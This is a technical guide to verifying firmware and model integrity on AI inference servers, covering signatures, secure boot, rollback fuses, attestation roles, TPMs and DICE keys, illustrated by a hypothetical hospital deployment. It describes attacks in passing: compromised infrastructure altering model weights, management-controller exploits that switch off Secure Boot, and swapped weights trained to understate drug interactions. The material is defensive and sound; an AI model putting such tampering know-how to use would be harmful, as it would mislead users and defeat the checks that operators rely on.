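# Verifying the firmware and model on AI inference hardware: secure boot, attestation and signed model loading

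## What has to be proved, and the parts that prove it

Verifying AI inference hardware means obtaining evidence, from outside a machine, about the firmware and the model it is running. Inference means using a trained model to answer requests. Firmware is the software stored in a chip or board that starts the hardware and controls it below the operating system. Most of the verification methods predate AI servers. Makers sign their software, machines reject unsigned code at start-up, and a device can produce an attestation, a signed report of what it has loaded, for someone elsewhere to check. Extending these methods to the model is newer, and not every installation has done it.

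The buyer needs to know whether the machine is running firmware F and model M, and where that information comes from. The source matters as much as the answer. A version number on an administrator's screen comes from software on the machine, so an attacker who has altered the machine may also control what the screen shows.

*Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) describes a joint demonstration by the chip maker NVIDIA and the firmware security company Eclypsium. It showed how a compromise beneath a model could affect the model's reasoning without ordinary security tools detecting it. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) reports that an attacker who compromises any one hardware component could change the weights, the learned numbers that make up most of a model. *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers,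 research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that users could receive faulty and dangerous answers. Eclypsium sells protection against this kind of attack. Its demonstration is good evidence that the attack is possible, but it provides no evidence of how often anyone attempts it.

In a hypothetical example, a hospital group buys 200 inference servers, each with eight accelerators (the GPUs or similar chips that do the model's arithmetic), for a total of 1,600. The servers run a model with 70 billion parameters. Each parameter takes 16 bits, or two bytes, so the weights fill 140 GB. The group has approved one set of firmware and one version of the model, and it wants to know whether all 200 servers are running them.

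### Digests, signatures and roots of trust

A digest lets the hospital check the 140 GB file on each server by comparing 32 bytes, instead of comparing the whole file with a master copy. A digest is a short, fixed-length value that a cryptographic hash function computes from a file. The SHA-256 function, for example, turns a file of any size into 256 bits (32 bytes). If one bit of one weight changes, the digest changes too, and there is no known practical way to build a different file with the same SHA-256 digest. The hospital still needs a trustworthy source for the correct digest, because an attacker who can replace the file may also be able to replace a digest stored next to it.

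The publisher creates a digital signature from the file's digest using a private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which the publisher gives out. A valid signature establishes that someone with access to the private key signed exactly these bytes, but not that the signer was careful or honest, or that the key hadn't been stolen.

The hospital must also know whose public key it is using. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named company or device. Certificates form chains. An accelerator maker's top-level key signs the certificate of an intermediate key, and the intermediate key signs the certificate of the key inside one accelerator. The hospital follows the signatures upward until it reaches a key it already holds and has decided to trust, called a trust anchor, and one trust anchor can cover all 1,600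 accelerators.

Some code on the machine must run before anything else can measure it. Checking therefore starts from a root of trust, the hardware and unchangeable code that every later check assumes will behave correctly. In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues use the term for components that someone has to vouch for because the device generates no evidence about them. RFC 9334 is the reference description of attestation from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. Under this definition, the chain of evidence ends in a decision to trust a manufacturer.

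### The layers of an inference server

Several layers of software, often from different suppliers, lie between the root of trust and the model's answer. A malicious change to any of them can matter.

| Layer | What it does | What a malicious version could do |
|---|---|---|
| Management controller (BMC) | A small separate computer on the server board; controls and updates the server remotely, even when it is off | Change start-up settings and firmware without the operating system's involvement |
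| Host firmware | Starts the main processors and hands over to the operating system | Start an altered operating system |
| Operating system | Runs programs and controls their access to memory and files | Read patient data, or swap files as they load |
| Driver | Passes work and data between the operating system and the accelerator | Alter weights on their way to the accelerator |
| Accelerator firmware | Starts and manages the accelerator | Interfere with the arithmetic below the driver |
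| Serving software | Loads the model, accepts requests, returns answers | Load another model, or add hidden instructions to each request |
| Model files | Hold the weights, configuration and tokenizer (the rules for splitting text into units) | Give wrong answers on an otherwise untouched machine |

"Firmware F" is a long list. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1*, from August 2026, gives versions for 21 separate items on a single AI server, 15 in the motherboard tray and six in the GPU tray. The items include power supplies, storage drives, network cards and the switches between chips. If the hospital's servers were of this type, its approved state would have 4,200 entries, and more in practice, since some entries hold two or three version numbers. Administrators can update this firmware from the host operating system or by a route that bypasses it, according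 to NVIDIA's *DGX B300 Firmware Update Guide*.

The management controller sits beside the other layers and has access to them. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's security researchers analyzed a widely used controller firmware from American Megatrends, found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote nine working exploits. One flaw was in the login code, so an attacker could exploit it without a password. Once the researchers controlled the management controller, they wrote directly to the chip that stores the host's start-up settings and confirmed that this could switch off Secure Boot, the host firmware's signature check. NVIDIA gave American Megatrends the details so that it could fix the flaws. Even after any fixes, if the hospital's approved list covers the operating system and the accelerators but not the management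 controller, it omits a part that can undermine both.

### Signed, enforced, reported, safe

Four statements about a component are easy to confuse: that it carries a valid signature, that the device enforces signatures, that the device reports what it loaded, and that the component is safe. A supplier can truthfully make any of the first three even if the next one is false.

Secure Boot is supposed to check the signatures on a server's start-up software, with each stage running the next only if its signature is valid, but on some servers it is off by default. Lenovo's *Secure Boot Configuration* documentation page marks the setting "Disabled (Default)". The check becomes active only when an administrator has enabled it, someone has enrolled a top-level key called the Platform Key, and the system is in User Mode. Dell's *PowerEdge* settings guide gives the same default for two older generations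 of its servers. The hospital could therefore receive 200 servers that run properly signed software without checking the signatures. In *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025), the US National Security Agency cites several recent vulnerabilities involving Secure Boot and tells system owners to query the configuration and compare the results with industry norms.

Now suppose the hospital has turned on Secure Boot everywhere. One server loads an older operating system kernel with a known flaw, and Secure Boot allows it because the signature is valid. To the security office across town, this server looks the same as its neighbors, because Secure Boot checks signatures locally and does not by itself send anyone signed evidence of what ran. Measured boot provides that evidence: each stage records the digest of the next, approved or not, and a security chip signs the record. Wisehart (2026),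 in *Remote Attestation*, distinguishes signed artifacts from signed measurements and points out that measurement can catch malicious drivers that carry valid signatures. Recording a bad driver does not stop it. In Wisehart's account, the protection comes from the response, for example when the organization refuses network certificates to a machine with the wrong measurements. Wisehart also calls measuring every step on every machine "a tremendous undertaking", and the record covers only start-up.

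An accurate attestation report can describe a vulnerable machine. NVIDIA's August release for the DGX B300 contains security updates for the GPU tray. A server still on the previous release could produce a genuine, correctly signed attestation of firmware with potential vulnerabilities that NVIDIA has since addressed. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes specifications for security chips, argues in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) that a software digest means something to a customer only when it is tied to something real, such as an audit of the code. Otherwise, the customer learns only that the machine runs a particular program, without knowing what that program is.

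The same limit applies more broadly to the model. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) presents a system that lets an outside auditor confirm which model and scoring rules a funding agency used, but notes that such proof does not show the model made a good decision. Similarly, proof that a hospital's servers run model M does not show whether M has summarized a medication list correctly. Ordinary attestation also does not cover each later computation. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) explains that, on small devices, attestation certifies the installed software but does not guarantee what the device then computes.

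### Who produces the evidence and who judges it

RFC 9334 divides the work of attestation into roles, which lets a buyer identify who is making each claim. The attester is the device that produces evidence about itself. The verifier appraises that evidence against a policy, and the relying party uses the result to make a decision. The verifier depends on two further roles. An endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches for the device's ability to measure and sign correctly, and a reference value provider states which measurements an approved component should produce.

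In the hospital, each server is an attester. It is also what RFC 9334 calls a composite device, because its accelerators can produce their own evidence, which a lead component collects and passes on. The chip makers are endorsers. The firmware suppliers publish reference values, and the hospital may add its own for the model. The verifier could be a program that the hospital runs on a separate machine. The patient-record system is the relying party, and it sends records only to servers that have passed. RFC 9334 gives a similar example, in which a healthcare system refuses to transmit electronic records to a system that is not known to be in a good state.

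Bicakci breaks the appraisal into three checks. The signature must be valid under the manufacturer's certificate chain, the measurement must match a reference that the checker trusts, and the report must contain a fresh random number, or nonce, sent by the checker. Without the nonce, an attacker could record a good report, alter the server and then replay the old report.

The verifier's result can reach the patient-record system in two ways. In the passport model, the server gets the result from the verifier and presents it to the patient-record system. In the background-check model, the server sends its raw evidence to the patient-record system, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for the result. The choice affects where the hospital must place its verifier and what happens when that verifier is offline. In either model, the result must have some consequence. The Trusted Computing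 Group warns that a verifier that only writes results to a log nobody reads has no effect on security.

One company can hold several roles. A server supplier might endorse the device, publish the reference values and also run the verifier as an online service. RFC 9334 permits such combinations, and they are convenient, but the buyer then relies on one company's word at every step. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) notes that attestation shifts trust to the hardware vendor's endorsements and the verifier's independence rather than removing the need for it. The buyer has more say over the verifier than over the endorsements. This hospital is unlikely to be able to make its own chips, but it can run its own verifier or pay an independent firm to do so.

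### Three settings

How much of this a buyer can arrange depends on who controls the hardware.

If the hospital owns the servers, it controls the building, the network and the passwords of the management controllers. It can run the verifier, set the policy and trust fewer devices than the manufacturer vouches for. Birkholz and colleagues note that physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible, so an owner may wish to accept only machines on its own premises, either by storing their keys directly or by running its own endorser. The hospital's verifier would then accept its 200 servers and reject an identical one in a stranger's workshop. Microsoft's article *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (September 2026), which names hospitals among such environments, notes that customers must now make trust decisions that a cloud provider used to handle. Because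 the model's weights sit on the hospital's machines, their publisher may also demand an attestation before releasing the key that decrypts them.

With a rented server, the provider owns the machine and controls its management controller and firmware, while the hospital typically controls the operating system and the software above it. Other customers may have used the same machine before. In 2019, Eclypsium discovered the Cloudborne attacks, in which malicious code planted in a management controller's firmware could persist from one tenant to the next. The hospital cannot inspect the provider's purchasing or update system. The Trusted Computing Group suggests that providers instead expose signals showing that the device comes from a trusted maker, has the expected serial number and runs the intended software version. The customer can check the maker's certificates independently. This check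 is most useful when the maker and provider are separate companies, but more and more cloud providers now design their own chips. A confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts and isolates from the host, reduces what the hospital has to trust, although a malicious host may still learn something through side channels, which are indirect signs such as timing.

A buyer can verify the least when using a hosted service. The hospital sends text to an API and receives text back, while the provider controls every layer in the table above, including the model files. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, treats the company that serves a model as a possible adversary that might lie about which model it has deployed or subvert the attestation. Ansari rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling AI at the point of use and found commercial technology in production for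 fifteen, but judged that this readiness holds only if the company serving the model cooperates. Some providers do offer evidence. Bicakci cites a Microsoft Azure service that runs a language model inside a confidential virtual machine and publishes a policy stating which versions of the model, runtime and system prompt it has approved. If a provider offers no such evidence, the hospital can rely only on the contract and whatever it can infer from the model's answers.

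### The runtime question and the component question

In all three settings, the evidence has to cover two things, which Microsoft frames as questions for the verifier to settle before anyone releases weights, keys or data. The first is whether to trust the runtime and the platform beneath it, which the verifier checks through attestation. The second is whether to trust components, such as the model weights, on the basis of trust in the system that built and delivered them. For this the verifier needs provenance, which is evidence of who produced a component, from what and by which process.

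Verifying only the firmware or only the model leaves a gap. Suppose all 4,200 firmware entries match the hospital's approved list, but someone with access to the storage system has replaced the weights with a version trained to understate drug interactions. The attestation is correct and the runtime is clean, but it runs the wrong model. Or suppose the hospital has verified the publisher's signature on the weights, but the server's management controller holds an implant. The model was genuine when it was read from disk, but the implant's owner can try to alter what happens afterward.

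Microsoft's policy therefore requires answers to both the component question and the runtime question, and it extends the component question to the system that built the model. That system is itself a runtime, so the verifier should ask for evidence about it too, and continue back until the chain reaches hardware the verifier accepts. This is hard to satisfy, because a model publisher may be willing to sign its files but unwilling or unable to attest the machines that made them. Without that evidence, a signature may not show whether the build machine met the buyer's policy. Runtime evidence can also go out of date, because a machine can change after it passes. Microsoft proposes treating the release of weights or keys as a lease that expires when fresh evidence no longer matches the approved state.

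The two answers must also refer to the same machine and the same model at the same time. A firmware report from server 112 and a signed list of model files on the publisher's website do not show that server 112 loaded those files. Something on the server must compute the model's digest as the model loads and include that digest in the evidence that the hardware key signs. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* describes this step as an engineering commitment that not all deployments make today. A supplier that offers "attested AI servers" may therefore be offering proof of F but not of M.

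## Making the device refuse unsigned firmware

Secure boot begins with code that nobody can change, and its signature checks continue stage by stage up to the operating system.

### The first code and the fused key

A chip's first instructions are stored in its boot ROM, memory whose contents are fixed during manufacturing. All chips of one design share the same ROM, so it can't hold a different key for each customer. Instead, many chips have fuses, one-bit cells that can change from 0 to 1 but never back. The device's manufacturer or owner uses them to record which signing key the chip should accept.

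NVIDIA's Jetson Orin, a small computer module for running AI in equipment such as robots and cameras, stores only a digest of the public key in its fuses. According to NVIDIA's *Secure Boot* guide, the digest takes 64 bytes, while a 3,072-bit RSA key takes 384. The full public key travels with the signed firmware. At power-on, the chip computes the digest of that key and compares it with the one in the fuses. If the two match, the chip uses the key to check the firmware's signature.

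An attacker can't replace the digest with that of another key, because a fuse bit can change from 0 to 1 but not back. Two unrelated 512-bit digests will have about 128 positions where the first has a 1 and the second a 0, and the attacker would have to reset all of them. Burning more fuses could stop the device from starting, but it wouldn't make the device accept the attacker's key in that slot.

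### The chain on a Jetson Orin

NVIDIA's *Jetson AGX Orin, Orin NX and Orin Nano Boot Flow* describes the stages that follow. The last firmware stage uses UEFI, the industry's standard interface between firmware and operating systems.

| Stage | What it does | Whose key signs it |
|---|---|---|
| Boot ROM | Loads the first firmware from storage | Nobody's; it is part of the chip |
| MB1 | Sets up memory and security settings | NVIDIA's |
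| MB2 | Continues start-up on the main processor | The owner of the fused key |
| UEFI | Finds and starts the operating system | The owner of the fused key |
| Loader and Linux kernel | Start the operating system | The owner of a key in UEFI's allowed list |

NVIDIA supplies MB1 only as a finished binary, so the customer can adjust its settings but can't rewrite it. The customer controls the later stages of the chain by choosing the fused key and the UEFI keys.

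The fused-key checks and UEFI's own checks are enabled separately. If a customer enables only UEFI's checks, UEFI will refuse an unsigned kernel, but nothing checks UEFI itself, so someone who can rewrite the module's storage could install a version of UEFI that accepts any kernel. NVIDIA strongly recommends enabling both.

When UEFI on an Orin can't start the kernel from the main file system, it tries another copy in a separate storage partition. This fallback keeps the device running after a failed update, but every copy needs a signature, including those in the recovery partition. Otherwise, the device may refuse the image it needs for a repair.

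UEFI is also a large program to trust. In *Bare-Metal Secure Boot on the NVIDIA Jetson Orin with wolfBoot* (2026), Ishikiriyama, writing for the security software company wolfSSL, describes replacing several megabytes of UEFI firmware, including file-system and network code, with a verifier of tens of kilobytes. wolfSSL has shown wolfBoot working on an Orin Nano developer kit, but only by loading it temporarily into memory. It can't yet start a full Linux system from the module's own storage.

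### Three chains in one server

Each of the hospital's servers has a main processor, a management controller and eight accelerators. These components all start from their own firmware, so evidence that one refuses unsigned firmware is not evidence that the others do.

On the main processor, UEFI Secure Boot relies on four stores of keys and digests. The NSA guidance explains their roles:

- The **forbidden list** (DBX) holds certificates and digests of start-up software that the machine must not run.
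- The **allowed list** (DB) holds certificates and digests of software that it may run.
- The **key-exchange keys** (KEK) authorize changes to both lists.
- The **platform key** (PK) authorizes changes to the key-exchange keys. A machine has only one.

Before the hospital's server runs an operating system loader, the firmware looks for a match in the forbidden list. A match blocks the loader, even if its signature is otherwise good. The firmware then checks the allowed list and blocks the loader if it finds no match there. Once the loader starts, it is responsible for checking the kernel.

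Blocking one program doesn't necessarily stop the server. If the blocked program controls a storage card, for example, the server may start from another disk instead. Firmware set for a fast start may also skip checking programs that it uses often or that haven't changed, according to the NSA. A slower mode checks more of them.

UEFI Secure Boot does not have to check all the firmware that enforces it. The UEFI rules reproduced in Microsoft's *UEFI Validation Option ROM Validation Guidance* treat the manufacturer's own firmware as protected if it is read-only or has a secure update process, and require signature checks on the rest. A buyer therefore needs to ask what checks the host firmware before it starts. On Intel systems, one option is Intel Boot Guard. *Signed Recovery*, a guide to the open-source UEFI code EDK II, lists it as a way to detect altered firmware.

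The host's four key stores don't control what the management controller runs. A complete chain of checks for the controller would begin with unchangeable code, either in the controller itself or in a separate security chip that checks the controller's storage before letting it start. The hospital should ask the server maker which arrangement it uses, who holds the signing key, and whether the controller checks its firmware at every start or only during updates. This chain is worth the trouble because NVIDIA's researchers used a compromised controller to switch off the host's checks.

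The accelerator has a third chain. In *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), Gu, Stephen and colleagues pieced together the boot sequence of the H100, an NVIDIA data-centre accelerator, from a company forum post, patents, open-source driver code and their own experiments. On some cards, an external Microchip security controller comes first. Next is the Foundation Security Processor, a small processor inside the GPU with its own boot ROM. Both the controller and this ROM check the processor's firmware.

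The host's driver then passes the GPU the first firmware for another small processor, which manages the GPU, along with a digest, a public key and a signature. The Foundation Security Processor checks these before letting the firmware run, so the driver can't make the GPU accept firmware that NVIDIA hasn't signed. The managing processor then starts a third processor, which handles security functions. Gu and colleagues could not see how the check at this step works, but inferred that it also uses an NVIDIA signature. Their later presentation, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), still names proprietary components as an obstacle to security analysis.

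For the hospital, this means that NVIDIA alone decides which firmware its 1,600 accelerators will accept, if they follow the H100's design.

### Blocking old versions

An attacker who can't forge a signature may still install an old release that the maker signed before anyone found its flaws. A signature check alone won't stop this attack, which is called a rollback. To block it, the device needs a record of the lowest version it should accept, stored so that an attacker can't change it to a lower one.

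NVIDIA's *Rollback Protection* explains how the Orin uses fuses to block older firmware. The device compares the firmware's version number with the minimum recorded in the fuses. Start-up stops if the firmware's number is lower and continues if it is equal or higher. If it is higher, the device also burns more fuses to raise the minimum.

Each step uses up one fuse. An ordinary binary counter wouldn't work, because going from 1 (binary 01) to 2 (binary 10) would require turning a one back into a zero. A counter with 32 fuses can advance only 32 times. If the maker issues three security increments a year, the counter lasts about 10.7 years. That could be long enough for a server but too short for a medical device that a hospital expects to keep for 15 years.

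The Orin has four groups of 32 fuses for this purpose, which gives 128 steps. They would last nearly 43 years at three steps a year, or 10.7 years at one a month. There aren't enough fuses to give every later stage its own counter, so a signed configuration file holds the minimum versions for MB2, UEFI and the other later stages, and the fuses protect the version of that file. Raising the minimum for UEFI therefore also uses one of the 128 steps. A maker can save steps by raising several minimums in one release and by leaving the counter alone when a release fixes no security flaw.

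In NVIDIA's example, a device expects UEFI version 3, and someone installs version 1. At the next start, the device logs a version mismatch with both numbers and stops. However, the Orin advances the fuse counter only if someone has burned a separate opt-in fuse, which is unburned by default. A device can also hold two copies of the configuration file, so that one remains usable if an update fails. The lower of their version numbers governs the counter, so the owner has to update both copies before the device locks out the old version.

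Some counters are beyond the owner's control. On DriveOS, its platform for vehicles, NVIDIA burns the minimum for its own firmware on the production line. Software can't change it later, so a vehicle computer already in service can't raise the minimum when NVIDIA discovers a new flaw. Because NVIDIA writes the number only once, it can use ordinary binary, which lets *N* fuses represent any value up to 2^*N* − 1.

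Advancing a counter also prevents the hospital from returning to the previous release if new accelerator firmware makes its model slower or unstable. The hospital should test the new release on a few servers first, and replace any old recovery images before advancing the counters on the rest.

### Detecting damage and recovering from it

Secure boot can turn damaged firmware into an outage. If an attacker corrupts the firmware on all 200 servers and each one correctly refuses to run it, patients' records are safe from the altered code, but the service is down. The US standards agency NIST addresses this in Special Publication 800-193, *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, which it says covers protecting firmware against unauthorized changes, detecting changes that get through and recovering from attacks. A draft of the guidelines explicitly offers them as a guide for procurement.

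*Turn Your Platform into a Fortress of Resilience*, by the firmware maker AMI (American Megatrends), lists parts beyond the host whose firmware needs protection, including management controllers, storage devices, network controllers and GPUs. Altered firmware has to be detected before the device runs it.

AMI summarizes three levels that a supplier might cite:

| Level | What every critical device must do |
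|---|---|
| Protected | Resist unauthorized changes to its firmware and critical data |
| Recoverable | Detect corruption and have a way to repair it |
| Resilient | Meet all the guidelines on protection, detection and recovery |

A "Protected" server might be unable to repair itself, so a technician could have to visit 200 machines after one bad update. A "Recoverable" server can repair itself but may have weaker defenses against unwanted firmware changes. For a hospital that depends on the service, "Resilient" is the right level to ask for. The levels apply to all critical devices, so the supplier should also say which devices it counted as critical. The claim is much weaker if it leaves out the network cards or the accelerators.

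Backup firmware needs the same checks as the main firmware. If a server loads an unsigned backup after rejecting its main firmware, an attacker can damage the main copy and supply their own backup. EDK II checks the signature on a recovery image against a list of accepted keys, according to *Signed Recovery*. The backup must also meet the minimum version set by rollback protection, or the device may refuse it or restore a known flaw.

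### Open designs for the root of trust

Most buyers can't inspect the circuits and first code that these chains depend on. Caliptra and OpenTitan are open-source hardware designs meant to change that. Caliptra is a block that chip designers can build into a larger chip, such as a processor or accelerator, to check and measure its firmware. OpenTitan includes a design for a separate security chip. Outside researchers can check either published design for mistakes, but they still need evidence that a finished chip matches it. The chip's manufacturer or owner also still chooses which signing keys the chip accepts.

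A buyer shouldn't assume that an accelerator on sale includes one of these designs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, most of them at the research organization RAND, listed two unfinished tasks: developing thoroughly vetted open-source hardware for secure boot, confidential computing and tamper-proofing, and getting it into leading AI chips. That standard is more demanding than including Caliptra or OpenTitan, so the paper doesn't rule out either design in a particular product. The sequence that Gu and colleagues reconstructed for the H100 has a Microchip controller and NVIDIA's own processors at its root.

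A supplier that advertises an open root of trust should be able to name the chip that contains it, the version of the design and any changes the supplier made to that design. The supplier should also say whether the root of trust controls the accelerator's firmware or only some other part of the server.

### Who holds the keys

The holder of the signing key decides what the device will run, and each possible holder brings a different risk.

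If the chip maker holds the signing key, as with the H100, the owner doesn't have to run a signing system but can't sign an emergency fix or approve a version the maker has abandoned. If an integrator holds the key, such as a company that builds a medical device around an Orin, it can combine and test all the parts. But if the integrator closes, there may be nobody left who can sign updates. If the owner holds the key, the owner has the most control, but losing the key can leave the device without updates, and a thief who gets it can sign malicious firmware.

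The Orin allows a compromise because it can store digests for three keys and accepts firmware signed with any of them that has not been revoked. An integrator could use the first key for daily work and give the hospital another as a backup. NVIDIA warns that all three digests must be stored when the device is first set up, and that the third key can never be revoked. Whoever holds the third key can always sign firmware for the device, so it belongs in the most secure storage. The newer Jetson Thor has room for 16 keys, 15 of them revocable. NVIDIA's Jetson Linux software has, since version 36.4.4, supported signing with a hardware security module, a device that signs without revealing the private key.

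The buyer may have more choice on the host side of a server. The NSA expects an ordinary machine to have the system vendor's platform key, along with key-exchange keys from the vendor and Microsoft. This default blocks unknown software but accepts many mainstream operating systems, so one of the hospital's servers might start an ordinary Linux system from a USB stick even though the hospital never approved it.

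If the hospital can enrol its own keys, it can limit the allowed list to the systems it has tested. It then has to maintain that list, including entries for any hardware whose drivers run at start-up. It could also put a different platform key on each server, so that a stolen key affects only one machine, but it would then have to sign each change to the key-exchange keys 200 times. Some suppliers require customers to enrol their own keys. The Foundries.io documentation page *Unified Extensible Firmware Interface (UEFI) Secure Boot* says customers are expected to take ownership of all four stores.

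### Closing development settings for good

Engineers need ways to load unfinished firmware and inspect a running chip. If these stay open after delivery, an attacker may be able to use them too. The buyer should find out which ones a fuse closes permanently and which are settings an administrator can reverse.

Fuse settings on the Orin are permanent. One fuse disables JTAG, a connection that engineers use to examine and control the processor. Another, called SecurityMode, blocks most further fuse changes. UEFI Secure Boot can be undone, but the method depends on how it was enabled. If someone enabled it while installing the firmware, turning it off requires reinstalling the firmware. If they enabled it later from Linux, anyone with access to the UEFI menu can turn it off by resetting the keys. NVIDIA recommends enabling it during firmware installation for production devices.

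In *Unable to burn SecurityMode fuse on Jetson Orin NX*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user fused a signing key, disabled JTAG and confirmed that secure boot worked, but SecurityMode still read 0 after two attempts to burn it. The same printout showed zeros for the two spare keys, the rollback opt-in and the rollback counter. Another participant suggested a different combination of fuses, but the thread closed without a report that it worked.

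The empty slots are all zeros and, unlike a finished digest, can still take any value, so someone able to write to the fuses might be able to add their own key. Secure boot can truthfully be described as "enabled" while these slots are empty. It is therefore better for a buyer to ask for the full fuse printout, which an administrator can produce on the device with `nv_fuse_read.sh`. NVIDIA advises burning all the necessary fuses in one operation, after a trial run, because mistakes are permanent.

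### Seeing a refusal

The most direct way to confirm enforcement is to try loading a harmless image with an invalid signature on a test unit. For a server's host processor, the hospital can do this from a USB stick, for example with a small UEFI program that only prints a line of text and is signed with a key not on the server's allowed list. If the text appears, the server isn't enforcing the list.

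The line's absence doesn't prove that the signature check works, because the USB stick might be faulty or the server might reject every image. In *Cannot enable UEFI Secure Boot with RSA4096 at flashing time*, another thread on NVIDIA's forum, an Orin Nano printed "Failed to verify kernel image signature" and didn't start, even though the developer was installing a system that was supposed to work. The hospital should therefore run the same program again with an accepted signature. If it can't enrol a key, it can copy an approved loader, change one byte in the copy and try to start both versions. Only the original should start.

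The tester should check whether the program itself runs, because a server that blocks it may still start normally from its own disk. The test should also use a full restart with the hospital's in-service settings, in case a faster mode skips some checks. Trying an older, validly signed release afterward will show whether rollback protection works.

For the management controller and the accelerators, the supplier will probably have to provide the altered images. The update program may reject an altered image before writing it to the device, which shows that the update check works but doesn't test the check at start-up. To test the start-up check, an engineer has to write the altered image directly to the storage chip, then restart the device. This may leave the device unusable, so the hospital should ask the supplier to demonstrate the test on a spare unit with a recovery image ready.

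A successful test covers only the machine tested. If ten of the 200 servers were misconfigured and the hospital tested 20 at random, it would miss all ten about one time in three. The hospital should therefore also read the settings on every server. According to Microsoft, the variable SecureBoot is 1 and SetupMode is 0 on a machine that is enforcing Secure Boot correctly. On Linux, the command `mokutil --sb-state` reports whether Secure Boot is on. The NSA warns that a machine in setup, audit or permissive mode is not enforcing anything, and that disk encryption or a working security chip doesn't show that Secure Boot is on. Because software on the server displays these readings, they are more useful for finding mistakes than for detecting attackers.

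## Giving each device a hardware key and checking it on delivery

A server that refuses unsigned firmware still can't prove which server it is unless it has its own private key, stored where no software on the machine can read it. With that key, the server can prove its identity by signing a nonce that the hospital sends. A machine with a perfect copy of the server's disks fails this test because the private key isn't on them.

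### How the key gets into the chip

Many chips store a device secret, a long random number, and compute the key pair from it each time they start, rather than storing the private key. Google's *Open Profile for DICE*, a set of design rules for such keys, requires a secret of at least 256 bits. A manufacturer can write the secret into the chip or have the chip generate it.

In injection, a secure facility generates the secret and a matching certificate in advance, and the factory writes both into the device. The facility should then destroy its copy of the secret. No test on the finished device can show whether the facility did so, and anyone with a surviving copy can use it to compute the private key and impersonate the server from another machine.

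With on-chip generation, there is no such copy. The chip combines at least 256 bits of its own randomness with at least 256 bits from the factory. It outputs only the public key, which a certificate authority in the factory certifies. An attacker would target the authority, because whoever controls it can certify a key that isn't in any chip. Google also lets the manufacturer keep a digest of each public key and have an online authority issue certificates later, on request. The factory then doesn't need its own authority, but the hospital may need the online service when it first checks a device.

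A device might also leave the factory without a secret. Under Google's rules, such a device uses all zeros as its secret, so anybody could compute its keys. The factory has to test each finished device to make sure that an all-zero secret doesn't produce the same values as the device does.

### Where the key is kept

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security processor that holds keys and start-up measurements for a server's host. An on-chip security processor does a similar job inside a larger chip, such as an accelerator. A secure element is a separate chip placed next to the component it attests.

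| Option | What it protects | Strong against | Weak against |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPM on the board | The host's identity, start-up record and disk-encryption keys | Malware or a dishonest administrator trying to copy its keys | Someone with probes on the wires between the TPM and the processor |
| On-chip security processor | The identity and firmware record of the chip it belongs to | Software on the host, and probes on the board | A flaw in the chip's own design, which the owner can't replace |
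| Separate secure element | A component with no safe place for a key, such as a management controller | Malicious firmware in that component | Someone who can open the server and tamper with the connection |

Probes on the wires between a TPM and the processor can reveal a disk-encryption key when the TPM releases it, according to NSA's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Use Cases* (2024), which recommends also requiring a PIN on Windows machines. The probes don't reveal the TPM's own private keys. A TPM built into the processor has no such wires. On a rented server, the "TPM" may be software with no link to a physical TPM, so the customer should ask the provider what hardware, if any, backs it.

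Each TPM has an endorsement key, which its manufacturer usually certifies. This key works like a serial number and can't sign messages, so the TPM needs a separate identity key for answering challenges. To certify an identity key, the hospital encrypts a random value so that only a TPM holding both keys can recover it. If the TPM returns the right value, the hospital signs a certificate for the identity key. The NSA expects owners to do this when they deploy a machine, but some server makers do it earlier. *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Boyens, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes a Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) server that came with a factory-made identity key and a second key for signing measurements.

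A single machine can have several hardware keys. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* covers a switch tray, which connects accelerators in a rack. The tray has five roots of trust, for the management controller, the processor's UEFI firmware, a programmable chip and two switch chips, plus a TPM for the operating system's loaders and some UEFI settings. Each of the six has its own key, with a certificate chain that ends at NVIDIA. The hospital's server is therefore likely to have several keys too.

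### DICE: a key that depends on the firmware

Many smaller parts of a server have no TPM. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) is a scheme that gives them a key and ties it to their firmware, so that changed firmware produces a different key. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) gives this formula for the first step, here in simpler symbols:

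S₁ = HMAC(S₀, H(L₁))

S₀ is the device secret, L₁ is the first layer of firmware and H is a hash function. HMAC is a keyed hash, which mixes a secret with a message. Nobody can predict its output without the secret, or recover the secret from the output.

When the device resets, the DICE code reads S₀, hashes the first layer and computes S₁. It then blocks access to S₀, erases any traces of it from memory, and starts the first layer, which receives S₁. Google's profile repeats the calculation for every later layer:

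Sₙ₊₁ = HMAC(Sₙ, H(Lₙ₊₁))

Suppose a network card in one of the hospital's servers has a loader (layer 1), main firmware (layer 2) and a management program (layer 3). An attacker alters only the main firmware.

| Secret | Approved firmware | Altered layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| S₁ = HMAC(S₀, H(L₁)) | A | A |
| S₂ = HMAC(S₁, H(L₂)) | B | X |
| S₃ = HMAC(S₂, H(L₃)) | C | Y |

The management program is unchanged, but its secret is different because it depends on S₂. The altered firmware can't compute B either, because that requires S₁, which the loader has to erase or lock before handing over control.

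Each layer derives a key pair from its secret, and the previous layer signs a certificate for the new public key with its own key. The certificate includes the inputs to the calculation, so the hospital can follow the chain down from the manufacturer and find the layer that changed. In Google's full version, the inputs also include the configuration, the authority that approves the firmware, and whether the device started in normal, debug or recovery mode. A card in debug mode therefore has a different key from one in normal mode, even if both run the same code.

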